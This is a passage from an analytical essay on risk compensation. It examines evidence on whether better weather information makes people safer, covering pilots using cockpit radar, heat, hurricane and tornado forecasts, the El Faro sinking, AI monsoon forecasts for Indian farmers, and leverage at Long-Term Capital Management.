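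But some pilots also attempted more because they had the display. One said, "It enabled me to continue the flight." Another would not otherwise have tried to wait in the air for better weather. Yuchnovicz and colleagues found that some pilots relied on the display so heavily that they failed to get essential information from other sources. The researchers had designed a stressful flight to bring out such misuse, so the share of poor decisions is weak evidence of how often pilots make them on ordinary trips.

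The image led to more diversions over Albuquerque but to worse decisions on the way to Wallops. A likely reason is that pilots without an image had different options in the two places. Over Albuquerque, they could look out of the window and judge whether to continue, and three of eight went on. Inside cloud, a pilot without an image can't see a gap to aim for, and can only ask controllers for a route or stay well clear of the storms. On the way to Wallops, the image gave pilots a third option, aiming for a gap on the display, which was worse than the other two.

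### Moving images and forecasts

Burgess and Thomas (2004), in *The Effect of NEXRAD Image Looping and National Convective Weather Forecast Product*, divided 48 pilots into three groups. One had no display, one could replay recent radar images as a loop to see how storms had moved, and one had a storm forecast laid over the radar map. Both displays made pilots significantly more aware of the situation, but Burgess and Thomas concluded that pilots still lacked information they needed to deal with the storms and would need substantial training to use either display safely.

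Knecht and Frazier (2015), in *The Influence of Looping Next-Generation Radar on General Aviation Pilots' Flight*, tested looping radar images under easier conditions than a real cockpit offers. On a laptop, 21 pilots, most with fairly little experience, watched an hour of simulated weather with no delay and then drew a route past two storm cells. One cell stayed still, and in most scenarios the other moved at 7 or 14 knots. The pilots didn't know that flying straight through the gap would always leave slightly more than 20 miles of clearance.

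Only 85 of the 210 routes kept 20 miles from the storms. Pilots did best when neither cell moved, and any movement, fast or slow, made their judgement worse. Pilots chose to go around the storms in 103 cases, and 83 of these detours passed too close. These pilots were trying to be careful but misjudged the distance, so this was not risk compensation. Most of the routes that passed too close fell only slightly short of 20 miles, and the average clearance in each scenario was between 17 and 20 miles. One pilot, however, drew a route that came within about 2 miles of the dangerous weather and another that almost touched it.

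The journal version, *Current NEXRAD Cannot Reliably Enable Safe Flight Around Heavy Weather* (2016), argues that pilots need predicted weather on the screen, plus a ring around the aircraft to help them judge distance. Knecht later showed 18 pilots three displays: past images only, past images with a single forecast, and past images with the probability of heavy weather at each place. The pilots rated how safe each display would keep them in hazardous weather, and the average scores were 2.8, 4.8 and 5.7 on a 7-point scale. When asked to explain the displays, only a few pilots described the main differences between the two kinds of forecast.

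Feeling safer could lead a pilot to fly closer to storms, so the obvious next step was to measure how close these pilots came. Knecht reports that the study's sponsors expressly ruled that out. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the forecasts made anyone safer or whether pilots offset the improvement by flying closer.

### Accident records

Boyd (2017), in *In-Flight Decision-Making by General Aviation Pilots Operating in Areas of Extreme Thunderstorms*, counted 141 thunderstorm accidents between 1996 and 2014 in general aviation, which is mostly private flying in small planes. About 70 percent were fatal. The rate per hour flown rose in the early 2000s and then fell, but neither change was statistically significant. Radar displays spread through small planes in these years, so a very large benefit or harm should have been visible, but with only about seven accidents a year, a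 moderate one could easily have gone unnoticed.

Boyd also tracked real flights between November 2016 and June 2017. Of 112 planes whose planned routes crossed an extreme storm, 77 passed within about 10 miles of it. Another 54 were heading for airports with such a storm nearby, and 45 of them landed, 42 with the storm within 14 miles. These figures leave out pilots who saw the forecast and stayed home, so they make pilots in general look less cautious than they are. Boyd did not know which planes had radar displays, but suggests that pilots may have flown so close to storms because they misread the displays, didn't know the danger, or felt pressure to finish the trip.

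The best evidence that the displays help is a comparison of planes with and without ADS-B In, a radio service that brings weather and traffic information into the cockpit. AOPA's *Study shows accidents less likely with ADS-B In* reports that D. Howell and J. King of the Regulus Group found accidents 53 percent less likely, and fatal accidents 89 percent less likely, in equipped aircraft. The data cover 2013 to 2017, according to Flying's *Is ADS-B In Helping*. The avionics trade association AEA adds that the reductions were statistically significant for weather accidents and for crashes into terrain.

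The 89 percent fall is much larger than the simulator results suggest. Some of it may reflect differences between owners, since people who pay for an optional safety device may also be more careful or fly newer planes, much as cautious drivers were more likely to obey seat belt laws. The service also warns of nearby aircraft, so weather images can't account for the whole fall. Even so, if pilots had taken much more risk in response to the images, owners with the service would have to differ greatly from those without it to produce such a large fall. The simulators also tested pilots who were already near a storm, whereas pilots with good weather information may avoid many storms hours earlier.

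The aviation press tends to view the displays favorably. AVweb's *Has NEXRAD Eliminated Thunderstorm Accidents?* credits them with a large fall over 20 years in accidents caused by flying into storms, a stronger claim than Boyd's figures support. The rate of fatal accidents of all kinds fell from 0.83 per 100,000 flight hours in fiscal year 2017 to an estimated 0.68 in 2024, according to the FAA's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025), but that rate doesn't separate weather from other causes.

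Embry-Riddle's *Weather Technology in the Cockpit Pilot Training Requirements* reports that for 20 years, 60 to 80 percent of weather accidents have been fatal, with no visible effect from cockpit weather data. But that share measures how deadly the remaining accidents are, so it would stay the same if the displays prevented half of the fatal and half of the non-fatal accidents.

Better equipment and training may also lead pilots to take on harder flights. In *Deficient aeronautical decision-making contributions to fatal general aviation accidents*, Boyd and Scharf found that private pilots with an instrument rating, which qualifies them to fly in cloud, were overrepresented threefold in fatal accidents where the pilot had disregarded a thunderstorm forecast. General Aviation News (2026) cites a US government study in which planes with "glass cockpits", which have screens instead of dials,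 had about twice the fatal accident rate of similar planes with conventional instruments.

These pilots may simply make longer trips in worse weather. But if they do so because of the screens or the rating, the extra exposure is itself risk compensation, and adjusting for weather and trip length would remove part of the effect the study was meant to measure.

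## Storm forecasts and the people in the storm's path

The evidence that better forecasts reduce harm is much stronger for people facing a heat wave or a hurricane than for pilots. Pilots sometimes have a reason to fly close to a thunderstorm, because their destination is on the other side, but most people facing a heat wave or a hurricane have no similar reason to approach the danger.

### Temperature forecasts and deaths

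*Fatal Errors* (Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine, 2023) matched the US National Weather Service's next-day temperature forecasts with the actual weather and every recorded death in the continental US from 2005 to 2017. In effect, it compared days in the same county and season that had the same temperature but different forecasts. Forecasters already use what they know, so the remaining errors should be close to random, and any difference in deaths should come from how people acted on the forecast.

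More accurate forecasts don't necessarily save lives. Suppose people take more precautions when the forecast is hotter, and every extra precaution helps. Forecasts that are a degree too hot might then prevent as many deaths as forecasts that are a degree too cool cause, and removing both errors would leave the number of deaths unchanged. In that case, accuracy saves lives only if the forecasts that are too cool cause more deaths than the ones that are too hot prevent.

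Shrader and colleagues found that imbalance. The middle columns of the table give extra deaths per 100,000 people over six days for each 1°C of error.

| Forecast average for the day | Days a year | Forecast too cool | Forecast too warm | Lives saved a year by halving errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0°C | 35 | −0.005 | 0.013 | 116 |
| 0 to 15°C | 136 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 790 |
| 15 to 30°C | 188 | 0.013 | 0.002 | 1,291 |
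| Above 30°C | 6 | 0.073 | 0.002 | 46 |

Only forecasts that were too mild had effects that were significant at the 5 percent level. On the hottest days, each degree by which the forecast was too cool increased deaths by about 3 percent of a normal day's total. Forecasts that were too hot by the same amount did not clearly reduce deaths.

Halving the forecast errors would save about 2,200 lives a year, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1,000 to 3,500. Nearly all of these lives would be saved on cool and warm days, because such days are so common. The benefit is a lower average loss, spread thinly over the year, and has little to do with tail risk.

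People's behaviour fits the death figures. On very hot days, each extra degree in the forecast led people to spend 40 fewer minutes on leisure and more time on chores, and household electricity use rose slightly, as it would if they stayed at home. Deaths from accidents also rose with forecast errors, though they didn't depend on the temperature itself. On days between 0 and 15°C, people spent about five more minutes on leisure for each extra degree in the forecast. So a forecast of pleasant weather makes people a little bolder, much as the trucking agent was bolder on clear days, and the death figures already include the effects of this.

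But these estimates include only how people respond to a particular forecast, given how much they trust forecasts now. In the offset ratio, 2,200 is an estimate of E, the expected fall in harm, not A, the actual fall. Shrader and colleagues acknowledge this and call for research on whether people use forecasts differently once they understand that forecasts have improved. They have some noisy evidence that people act on forecasts more in counties where forecasts are usually accurate, and they conclude that 2,200 may be too low.

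Heavier reliance on forecasts also makes each miss more harmful, as it did for the firm with the big convoys. In the model of storm deaths, though, deaths from forecast errors rise with the square of the error. Halving the errors cuts those deaths by three quarters, so a miss of a given size would have to become four times as deadly to cancel the gain, which seems unlikely.

### Hurricane forecasts and damage

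In *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, Molina and Rudik (2024) studied the 31 hurricanes that struck the continental US between 2005 and 2022. For each county and storm, they rebuilt the official wind forecasts for the three days before landfall. They compared these forecasts with the actual winds, the damage, and federal spending on protection and recovery.

Officials act on the forecasts. Counties with forecast winds of more than 30 metres per second (67 mph) received about $36 million more for protective work, such as evacuations and temporary levees, than counties where forecasters expected almost no wind. Among counties that experienced similar winds, those where the forecast was 4 to 6 metres per second too low suffered $47 million more damage than those with an accurate forecast, and those where it was 8 to 10 metres per second too low suffered over $220 million more.

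In 2007 the US government began a programme to improve hurricane forecasts. Errors in forecast wind speed had been shrinking by about 0.4 percent a year before the programme, and shrank by about 3 percent a year after it began. Molina and Rudik estimate that this faster progress cut the total cost of hurricanes, including the cost of protection, by 19 percent, or about $2 billion per storm. All of the benefit came from counties that had hurricane-force winds. Unlike the temperature forecasts, the hurricane forecasts reduced rare, very large losses.

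The 19 percent figure assumes that people minimise the combined cost of damage and protection and know how accurate the forecasts are. Molina and Rudik need this assumption because, without a record of every sandbag and boarded window, they infer the value of a better forecast from how steeply damage rises with the square of the forecast error. Blackwell's theorem already implies that such people can't lose from a better forecast, so the estimate can't detect an offset caused by people who overrate the forecasts. The extra damage after forecasts that were too low is more direct evidence, since it doesn't depend on anybody behaving optimally.

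In the appendix, Molina and Rudik found that, for a given forecast wind speed, protective spending was higher where the forecast was more certain, which points away from risk compensation. Like the Kelly bettor, officials with better information committed more money, but they spent it on protection.

### Why most people don't use up the safety

A person who learns that a hurricane will hit can leave or board up the windows, and one who learns that it will miss can carry on as usual. Neither gains anything by moving closer to the storm. The trucking agent earned money on every extra truck, and a farmer can plant more land when the forecast is good, but a household has one house and can't respond to a good forecast by putting more at risk. With the stake fixed, a correctly read forecast reduces the average loss without increasing the worst loss.

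The number of people and buildings in a storm's path is fixed only in the short run. If better forecasts make a coast feel safer, more people may build there over the decades, and the next large storm will then destroy more. Neither study could have found this, because both compare places as they were when the weather arrived. Insurance may also reduce the benefit of better forecasts. Molina and Rudik note that fully insured households have less reason to protect their homes, however good the forecast is.

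A narrower forecast could also mislead people near its edge. The US National Hurricane Center publishes a "cone of uncertainty" around the forecast track, and sizes it using recent forecast errors so that the storm's centre stays inside about two thirds of the time. The cone narrows as forecasts improve, but the storm doesn't shrink, and dangerous winds can reach far outside the cone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cone extends 100 km to either side of the forecast track and damaging winds reach 80 km from the storm's centre. If track errors follow a bell curve, a household 90 km from the track has about a 41 percent chance of damaging winds. Forecasts then improve until the cone extends only 50 km to either side. The household's chance is now about 42 percent, but the house is 40 km outside the cone. A family that prepares only when its home is inside the cone would stop preparing,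 although its danger has barely changed. Farther out, the danger does fall, for example from about 24 percent to 9 percent at 150 km from the track.

The old forecast cone contained a hidden safety margin, like the coarse radar image that kept pilots away from storms. Officials seem to avoid the mistake of treating distance from the forecast track as safety. Once Molina and Rudik accounted for the wind and rain forecasts, a county's distance from the track made no difference to its protective spending. Their spending data can't show whether households near the cone's edge are as careful.

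### Tornado warnings

Tornado warnings give people minutes to act, while hurricane forecasts give them days. Simmons and Sutter (2008), in *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Tornado Casualties*, examined American tornadoes from 1986 to 2002 and found that warnings consistently reduced injuries, by more than 40 percent at some lead times (the time between the warning and the tornado).

According to Live Science's *Early Tornado Warnings Not Always Helpful*, deaths fell when people had up to about 15 minutes of warning, but longer warnings seemed to be associated with more deaths than no warning. Risk compensation could explain this, since people with half an hour to spare might finish an errand or try to drive away and then be caught in the open.

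Only about 300 of the 18,000 tornadoes killed anyone, which is too few to support that explanation, and the researchers think a handful of the most severe storms produced the result. One tornado that hits a town can affect the death toll more than hundreds that hit fields. The most violent tornadoes may also be the easiest to see coming. If so, they would have long warnings and many deaths without the warnings causing the deaths. Chatwin, a student who reviewed the work, calls the effect on deaths inconclusive and says extra lead time stops helping at 30 minutes, not 15. The later book *Economic and Societal Impacts of Tornadoes* makes the weaker and much less worrying claim that lead times beyond 15 minutes bring no further reduction in casualties.

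The evidence on false alarms is better. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. A rise of one standard deviation in that share increased expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent, probably because people learn to ignore warnings. The national share fell over the study period, which reduced deaths by 4 to 11 percent.

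Greater trust in forecasts therefore saved lives, at least when the forecast was a warning. The weather service couldn't have saved as many by issuing more tornado warnings, because the harm from added false alarms would have offset about all of the benefit. Trusting a forecast that makes a route look safe is more dangerous.

### The loss of the El Faro

On the evening of September 29, 2015, the cargo ship El Faro left Jacksonville, Florida, for San Juan, Puerto Rico, with 33 people aboard. A tropical storm, Joaquin, was moving toward the Bahamas, close to the ship's direct route. Two days later the ship sank near the centre of Joaquin, by then a major hurricane, and everyone aboard died. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board recovered the ship's voyage recorder from about 15,000 feet down and described the voyage hour by hour in *Sinking of the US Cargo Vessel El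 Faro*.

The captain knew about the storm and planned to pass south of it. A month earlier he had avoided another storm, Erika, by sailing down the Florida coast and through the Old Bahama Channel. This time he stayed close to the direct route and made two small course changes. On the morning of September 30, he and the chief mate agreed that a bigger change wasn't warranted "for a 40-knot wind."

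The captain had two main sources of weather information. A satellite terminal on the bridge printed the National Hurricane Center's text advisories with little delay. He relied on a commercial program called the Bon Voyage System, which showed the storm and the ship's route together on a screen. Its storm data were typically 6 hours old when they reached his email, and older still by the time he opened the file.

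Late that evening the third mate called the captain twice and suggested turning farther south. The second mate called at 1:20 a.m. with a similar suggestion after hearing on satellite radio that the hurricane had strengthened. The captain kept to his route. At 4:45 a.m. he downloaded a file whose storm data matched an advisory that had reached the bridge almost 12 hours earlier. Less than two minutes later, the terminal received an advisory that put the ship 11 nautical miles from the storm's centre, though later analysis put the distance at about 28. Soon afterwards the captain complained of "conflicting reports as to where the center of the storm is." He had thought the storm was to the north, but it was to the east.

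Water was coming into a cargo hold through an open hatch, and cars had broken loose. One car probably broke a seawater pipe, which let in more water than the pumps could remove. The ship leaned far enough to starve the engine of oil, and without power the crew couldn't steer. The captain ordered the crew to abandon ship at 7:29.

The official forecasts contributed too. Joaquin strengthened and moved farther south than forecasters had expected, and according to findings published by Professional Mariner, the program's supplier built its storm maps from those forecasts. The display therefore showed a forecast that was both wrong and out of date, and the ship's officers didn't know it was out of date.

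In *Are We Ready for the Next Hurricane Season?*, testimony to the US Senate, NTSB board member Dinh-Zarr (2018) says the captain had enough information to choose a safe route. He may have felt confident about his course, and most likely didn't realise that the text advisories were more current than the program. If so, he overrated the program's forecast when the newer advisories were already on the bridge. The NTSB also blamed the company for weak oversight and poor training, and the bridge crew for deferring to the captain.

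One voyage can't show whether the captain would have stayed farther from the storm without the display. But his situation was much more like the pilots' than a coastal household's. He had cargo to deliver, the direct route ran near the storm, and a plan to pass just south of it depended on knowing where it was heading.

### AI hurricane models

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, launched an experimental model for tropical cyclones in June 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that meteorologists welcomed it as a breakthrough because it could predict both a storm's path and its strength. The National Hurricane Center used its forecasts that season, and according to The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025’s huge hurricanes*, the model performed very well.

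Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes tests on cyclones from 2023 and 2024, in which the model's three-day forecasts were as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. That improvement would have taken about ten years at the usual rate of progress. The company published its results in Nature in August 2026. If Molina and Rudik's estimates apply here, ten years of progress in wind forecasts is worth very roughly $5 million per storm to each county that has hurricane-force winds.

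The model may also improve forecasts of the rarest storms. In 2005, Katrina strengthened more than forecasters expected just before landfall, so they greatly underestimated the wind in some counties. Google DeepMind now generates 1,000 possible futures for each storm, up from 50 in 2025, partly to capture sudden strengthening like Katrina's. If this works, people will have less reason for false confidence than the investor in the Merton example.

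There is still little evidence that the new forecasts have changed anyone's decisions. Google DeepMind says its model helped the National Hurricane Center predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and strike Jamaica in 2025, and that the early warning gave teams on the ground critical time to prepare. It gives no figures for evacuations or for ships that changed course.

Households would probably use an extra day to prepare or leave. A shipping company could use it to keep vessels in port or to plan routes that pass closer to storms. A better model might have predicted Joaquin's move to the south, but the files in the captain's email would still have been hours old.

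## Monsoon forecasts given to Indian farmers

Unlike a household in a hurricane's path, a farmer can put more at risk when the forecast is good, by planting more land and spending more on seed, fertiliser and labour. Farmers in the southern Indian state of Telangana get about 80 percent of the year's rain from the summer monsoon. Those without irrigation spend this money around the start of the rains and learn months later whether they have earned it back.

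The monsoon in Telangana usually starts in early or mid-June, but the date varies with a standard deviation of about 20 days. *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) uses Indian district records from 1997 to 2022 to estimate that a start about a week and a half late cuts rice yields by 1 to 1.7 percent and cotton yields by 2.6 to 4.3 percent, even when total rainfall is the same. A farmer who expects an early start therefore has reason to plant more, and to plant more cotton.

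### A trial in 250 villages

In May 2022 Burlig and colleagues randomly divided 250 villages in Telangana into three groups. They offered farmers in 100 villages a forecast of when the monsoon would start, offered farmers in 50 villages insurance against a late monsoon, and kept the other 100 as a control group. The study followed about 1,240 households.

The forecast came from a method developed at the Potsdam Institute, a German climate research centre. Field staff told farmers that the method's forecasts had been within a week of the true start of the monsoon in 37 of the past 50 years, and correct in all of the last 10. That year's forecast correctly predicted that rain would begin between June 11 and 19, pause for about ten days, and become continuous after June 29.

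Before giving farmers the forecast, the researchers asked each one to spread ten beans over a calendar to show when they expected the monsoon to arrive. Their expectations differed by up to four weeks. The forecast was for an average year, so it was bad news for farmers who expected an early monsoon and good news for those who expected a late one. The researchers split the farmers into thirds by expectation and compared each third with control farmers who had similar expectations.

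| Farmer had expected | News in the forecast | Land planted | Spending on inputs | Share growing a cash crop | Farm profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early monsoon | Bad | −22% | −9% | +1.5 points | −$401 |
| Average monsoon | Neutral | −3% | −4% | +4.5 points | −$119 |
| Late monsoon | Good | +21% | +31% | +17 points | −$65 |

Farmers risked more after a forecast that was good news and less after one that was bad news. The evidence is stronger for good news, where the increases in spending and cash crops were both statistically significant. After bad news, only the reduction in land cultivated was clearly more than chance.

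The middle row is the most useful for risk compensation. These farmers already expected the right date, so the forecast mainly made them more certain of it. If greater certainty alone made people bolder, as in the Merton example, they should have invested more. Their overall investment barely changed, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest increase. Average investment across all three groups also barely changed, because the other two groups' responses cancelled out.

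Insurance worked more like a seat belt, protecting farmers whatever they had believed beforehand. It paid up to about $190 if the rains came at least 15 days late. Insured farmers who had expected an early or average monsoon invested significantly more, while the pessimists didn't change their investment. Optimists who received a forecast instead became more cautious.

The forecast made households better off on average and raised food consumption per person by 7 percent. The gain in overall economic well-being was largest among the farmers who got bad news, even though their farm profits fell. Some of them may have shifted effort from farming to other businesses, but the evidence for that is weak.

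The good-news farmers got little for their extra spending, probably because heavy floods hit Telangana in July. More than half the farmers in the study reported crop losses from flooding or storms. Among those who reported none, good-news farmers earned about $500 more than farmers in the control villages. The good-news group as a whole earned $65 less than the control farmers, which implies that its members with crop losses earned very roughly $500 less. Either difference could be due to chance, and the researchers had not planned to split the sample this way. But it makes sense that farmers who had spent more on their crops lost more to the flood. The forecast covered the start of the rains but not floods, so an accurate forecast of one danger led these farmers to put more money at risk from another.

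*The value of forecasts* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, concluded that forecasts reduce farmers' exposure to risk. That fits the optimists, who would otherwise have planted too much for the season that came, but it is harder to reconcile with the pessimists, who planted a fifth more land just before a flood.

The forecast was right in 2022, so the trial can't show what happens when farmers follow a wrong one. Based on the track record that field staff quoted, the forecast would be off by more than a week in about one year in four.

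### Following a forecast that is often wrong

The India Meteorological Department, the government weather service, has issued monsoon forecasts since the nineteenth century, and many have been poor. In *Forecasting Profitability*, Rosenzweig and Udry (2013) studied the forecast it issues around the end of June for total rainfall from July to September. Between 1999 and 2010, forecasts of above-normal or below-normal rain for India as a whole were right only slightly more than half the time.

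The forecast's accuracy varied by place. In four villages in the state of Maharashtra, higher forecasts tended to precede more rain, with correlations from 0.17 to 0.45. In two villages in Andhra Pradesh, the correlations were negative. Farmers in the Maharashtra villages spent more at planting when the forecast was higher, while those in the Andhra villages showed no clear response. In a national survey of 2,219 farmers, responses were also stronger where the forecast was more accurate, and they were weaker on irrigated land. Farmers seem to know fairly well how far to trust this forecast, and to be better calibrated than the pilots who mistook an old radar image for a live one.

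*Assessing the Benefits of Long-Run Weather Forecasting for the Rural Poor* (Rosenzweig and Udry, 2019) reports that a pessimistic forecast cut planting spending by more than 18 percent in villages where the forecast had some skill, and by 4.4 percent where it had little. In the villages with skill, following a correct forecast raised profits by 11.5 percent, and following a wrong one lowered them by the same amount.

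If the forecast is right with probability q, the average gain is then 11.5 × (2q − 1) percent, where 2q − 1 is the edge in the Kelly rule. A forecast that is right 60 percent of the time adds an average of 2.3 percent to profits. Suppose its accuracy improves to 70 percent, and farmers respond 50 percent more strongly because they trust it more. If gains and losses grow in proportion, the average gain triples to 6.9 percent. The forecast is now wrong in 30 years out of 100 instead of 40, but each wrong forecast costs about 17 percent of profits instead of 11.5.

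Rosenzweig and Udry's 2013 simulations give the same result. In one run of 20 seasons, a farmer who spent a fixed 10,300 rupees at planting earned an average of 42,300 rupees a year. A farmer who adjusted to the forecast spent 8 percent more and earned 10 percent more, but profits varied much more. The worst year was one when poor rain followed a good forecast.

They quote a newspaper account of a farmer in that position, Laxman Vishwanath Wadale of Maharashtra. In 2012 he spent nearly 25,000 rupees on seed and fertiliser after the weather service stood by its forecast of a normal monsoon. By late July, rainfall was 22 percent below normal and his fields were parched.

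Rosenzweig and Udry estimate that farmers would have maximised their expected profit by spending 42,000 rupees, more than three times what they actually spent. Spending that much maximises average profit, as Kelly's gambler does by betting everything, and a family without insurance has good reason to spend well below it. Still, most of these farmers were probably spending too little, so a forecast that made them bolder could help.

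Nearly all the benefit of a better forecast came from farmers acting on it more boldly. When the simulated forecast's correlation with rainfall rose by 0.1 and farmers kept responding as before, average profits rose by only about 250 rupees. When they responded more strongly, profits rose by 43,000 rupees. That figure is hard to believe, since it more than doubles the starting profit, but the direction is plausible. A cap on stakes would therefore protect farmers in years when the forecast is wrong, but it would give up most of the gain.

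Rosenzweig and Udry suggest insurance that pays when bad weather follows a good forecast. Ordinary rainfall insurance pays the same amount in every drought, but a drought costs farmers more when a good forecast has led them to plant heavily.

### AI forecasts for 38 million farmers

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry began sending farmers AI-based forecasts by text message. According to the Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative, a University of Chicago programme that worked with the ministry, 38 million farmers received a forecast of the monsoon's arrival four weeks ahead. The messages went to 13 states. Precision Development, a non-profit, led their design and tested them with farmers. Its *Pioneering AI powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers* (2025) calls this the world's largest targeted use of AI weather forecasts for farmers.

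*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) describes how the researchers tested six global AI weather models on predicting the local start of the monsoon, found that some had useful skill, and blended two of them into probabilistic forecasts.

The researchers also had to define the start of the monsoon in a way that would suit farmers. A few wet days followed by a dry spell can kill seedlings, so *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) counts a five-day wet spell as the start only if no ten-day dry spell follows within 30 days. The researchers also ignored rain that fell before the monsoon reached Kerala, at India's southern tip, because farmers in focus groups generally didn't regard April or May rain as monsoon rain.

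The AI forecast did well in its first season. The monsoon stalled in 2025, and Google's *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* shows that the forecast predicted a two-week dry spell 15 days ahead. But the forecast gives probabilities, and checking their calibration will take many more seasons. Neighbouring districts have similar weather, so a year of forecasts for the whole country amounts to only a few independent trials.

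There is much less evidence about what farmers did with the messages. Google says the programme helped them decide when to plant, whether to buy more seed, and whether to switch crops or wait. Kulkarni (2026), in *How AI Weather Forecasts Are Transforming Farming In Telangana*, reports a World Bank finding that AI forecasts let small farmers in the state save up to $560. But in the Telangana trial, the average household's savings net of debt rose by $184, an increase that could easily have been due to chance.

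Neither claim shows whether farmers planted more land or borrowed more after a favourable message. No published trial seems to have compared the stakes of farmers who got the national forecasts with those of similar farmers who didn't. The 2022 trial is an imperfect substitute, because staff working with an organisation the farmers trusted told them the forecast and its record of hits and misses in person. A text message probably changes fewer minds and may leave people less aware of how often the forecast is wrong.

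In the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*, a ministry official says the programme lets farmers plan "with greater confidence". More AI forecasts are coming, since the weather service launched its own AI monsoon model in May 2026 (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*).

### When everyone follows the same forecast

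The 2025 programme made one forecast for each cell of two degrees latitude by two degrees longitude, a little over 200 km across. About 70 such cells would cover India, so an average forecast went to roughly half a million farmers or more. An error in a forecast reaches all of them in the same season, much as investors with similar models can lose money on the same trade at the same time.

Suppose 1,000 farmers each guess when the rains will come, and each has a 40 percent chance of guessing wrong and losing one unit. If the guesses are independent, about 400 farmers lose each year, and the number almost always falls between 350 and 450. Now suppose they all follow the same forecast, which is wrong only 20 percent of the time. The average number of losers halves to 200, but all 1,000 farmers lose together in about one year out of five, and nobody loses in the other years. The worst year is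 more than twice as bad as before, even though no farmer has planted more land.

Real farmers are somewhere between these extremes. Their guesses were never fully independent, since most farmers in the Telangana trial learned about the season from other farmers. Even so, nearly half of the variation in expectations was among people in the same village. Farmers who received the forecast moved only part of the way towards it, ending up 26 percent closer to the true date than the control farmers. Farmers who keep some of their own opinion still differ somewhat from one another. A forecast that gives probabilities may also keep their decisions varied, because a farmer who has borrowed to plant cotton can wait for better odds than a neighbour sowing saved seed.

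A farmer whose crop fails can usually borrow from a neighbour or work on the neighbour's land, but not if the neighbour relied on the same forecast and lost the crop too. Rosenzweig and Udry think farmers' willingness to follow such an unreliable forecast suggests that they have ways of sharing losses. Those arrangements would be weakest in years when the forecast misled everybody.

The closest thing to a measurement comes from Rosenzweig and Udry's *Rainfall Forecasts, Weather and Wages over the Agricultural Production Cycle*, which uses district wages from 2005 to 2010. After a good forecast, fewer workers leave their villages to look for work elsewhere. If the rains then fail, more people compete for less harvest work, and wages fall further than they would from bad weather alone. The forecasts improved the allocation of labour on average but made wages more volatile. Landless workers,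 who had invested nothing in seed, bore some of that volatility.

No study seems to have measured how much a shared forecast makes farmers' own losses coincide. The Telangana trial couldn't measure this because its sample of about 500 households, spread over 100 villages, was too small to affect wages or crop prices. The national programme could allow a test, because farmers on either side of a forecast cell boundary have nearly the same weather but can receive different forecasts. Researchers could compare what these farmers planted and what they lost.

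The weather service forecast that the 2026 monsoon would reach Kerala by May 26, five days early. The rains came late, and *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) describes erratic June rain that shortened the time for sowing. Farmers farther north had little reason to act on the Kerala date, since it has almost no correlation with the start of the rains elsewhere, as Burlig and colleagues note. They also had reason for caution, because the weather service expected only 90 percent of normal rain, as *Monsoon 2026 has arrived* (Sangomla, 2026) reports. An early start and a poor season call for opposite decisions about how much to plant, and a farmer who heard only the Kerala forecast would have been wrong about both the start and the season.

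## Long-Term Capital Management and the leverage its models allowed

The American investment fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) had good forecasts for almost four years, unlike the Telangana farmers, who bet more on one season after one good forecast. By early 1998 it held about $125 billion of investments with less than $5 billion of its own money. In August and September it lost about nine tenths of its remaining capital.

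The fund began trading in February 1994 under John Meriwether, who had headed a bond-trading group at the bank Salomon Brothers. His partners included Myron Scholes, known for his work on pricing options, and Robert Merton, under whose rule investors should hold more of an asset when its volatility falls.

### Small gains and borrowed money

The fund looked for pairs of nearly identical securities with different prices. It bought the cheaper one and sold the more expensive one short, which means borrowing a security, selling it, and buying it back later to return it. If the two prices converged, the fund made money regardless of how the overall market had moved.

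*Arbitrage*, a chapter of Donald MacKenzie's 2006 book *An Engine, Not a Camera*, describes these trades from interviews with the people who made them. The simplest was in US government bonds. Investors pay slightly more for the newest 30-year bond because it is easier to resell, but it loses that advantage as newer bonds come out, so a trader can sell it short and buy the previous one. Another trade was in the shares of Royal Dutch and Shell, two companies that split one group's income 60 to 40. Their share prices should have kept a matching ratio, but in 1997 Royal Dutch was about 8 percent too expensive relative to Shell.

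LTCM's gains were tiny compared with the size of its positions. On one interest-rate trade, it made $35 million from a position of $5 billion, or 0.7 percent. But it had put up only $100 million to $125 million of its own money and borrowed the rest, with the securities as collateral, so its return on its own money was 28 to 35 percent in eight months or less. Lenders usually advanced about 98 percent of the price of a US government bond.

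Such a trade makes a profit if the trader holds both sides until the bonds mature, but the price gap can widen before then. At a leverage of 50, a 2 percent loss on the position wipes out the trader's capital, so the trader may be unable to hold the trade to maturity.

### A fund that was safer than promised

LTCM told its investors to expect volatility of 20 percent a year. Its risk model gave 14.5 percent, and according to MacKenzie the actual figure was 11 percent. Investors earned about 20 percent after fees in 1994, 43 percent in 1995, 41 percent in 1996 and just under 20 percent in 1997, which almost tripled their money.

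At the end of 1997 the fund returned about $2.7 billion to investors, more than a third of its capital, and kept its positions about the same size. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, a committee of senior US officials, later investigated the fund. Its report, *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), describes the payout as a decision to raise leverage by shrinking capital instead of adding to positions.

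Holding the same positions on 36 percent less capital raises volatility from 11 percent to about 17 percent. The fund's volatility had been 9 points below the level it had promised, and the payout removed about 6 of those points, an offset of roughly 0.7.

Some investors make this a fixed rule, called a volatility target. They set leverage by the formula

leverage = target volatility / measured volatility without borrowing

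so if measured volatility halves, they double their leverage. Measured risk then always returns to the target, which is risk homeostasis written into policy, with an offset of exactly 1. The rule treats a quiet spell as proof that the investments have become safer, and it calls for the most borrowing when the measured risk is furthest below the true one.

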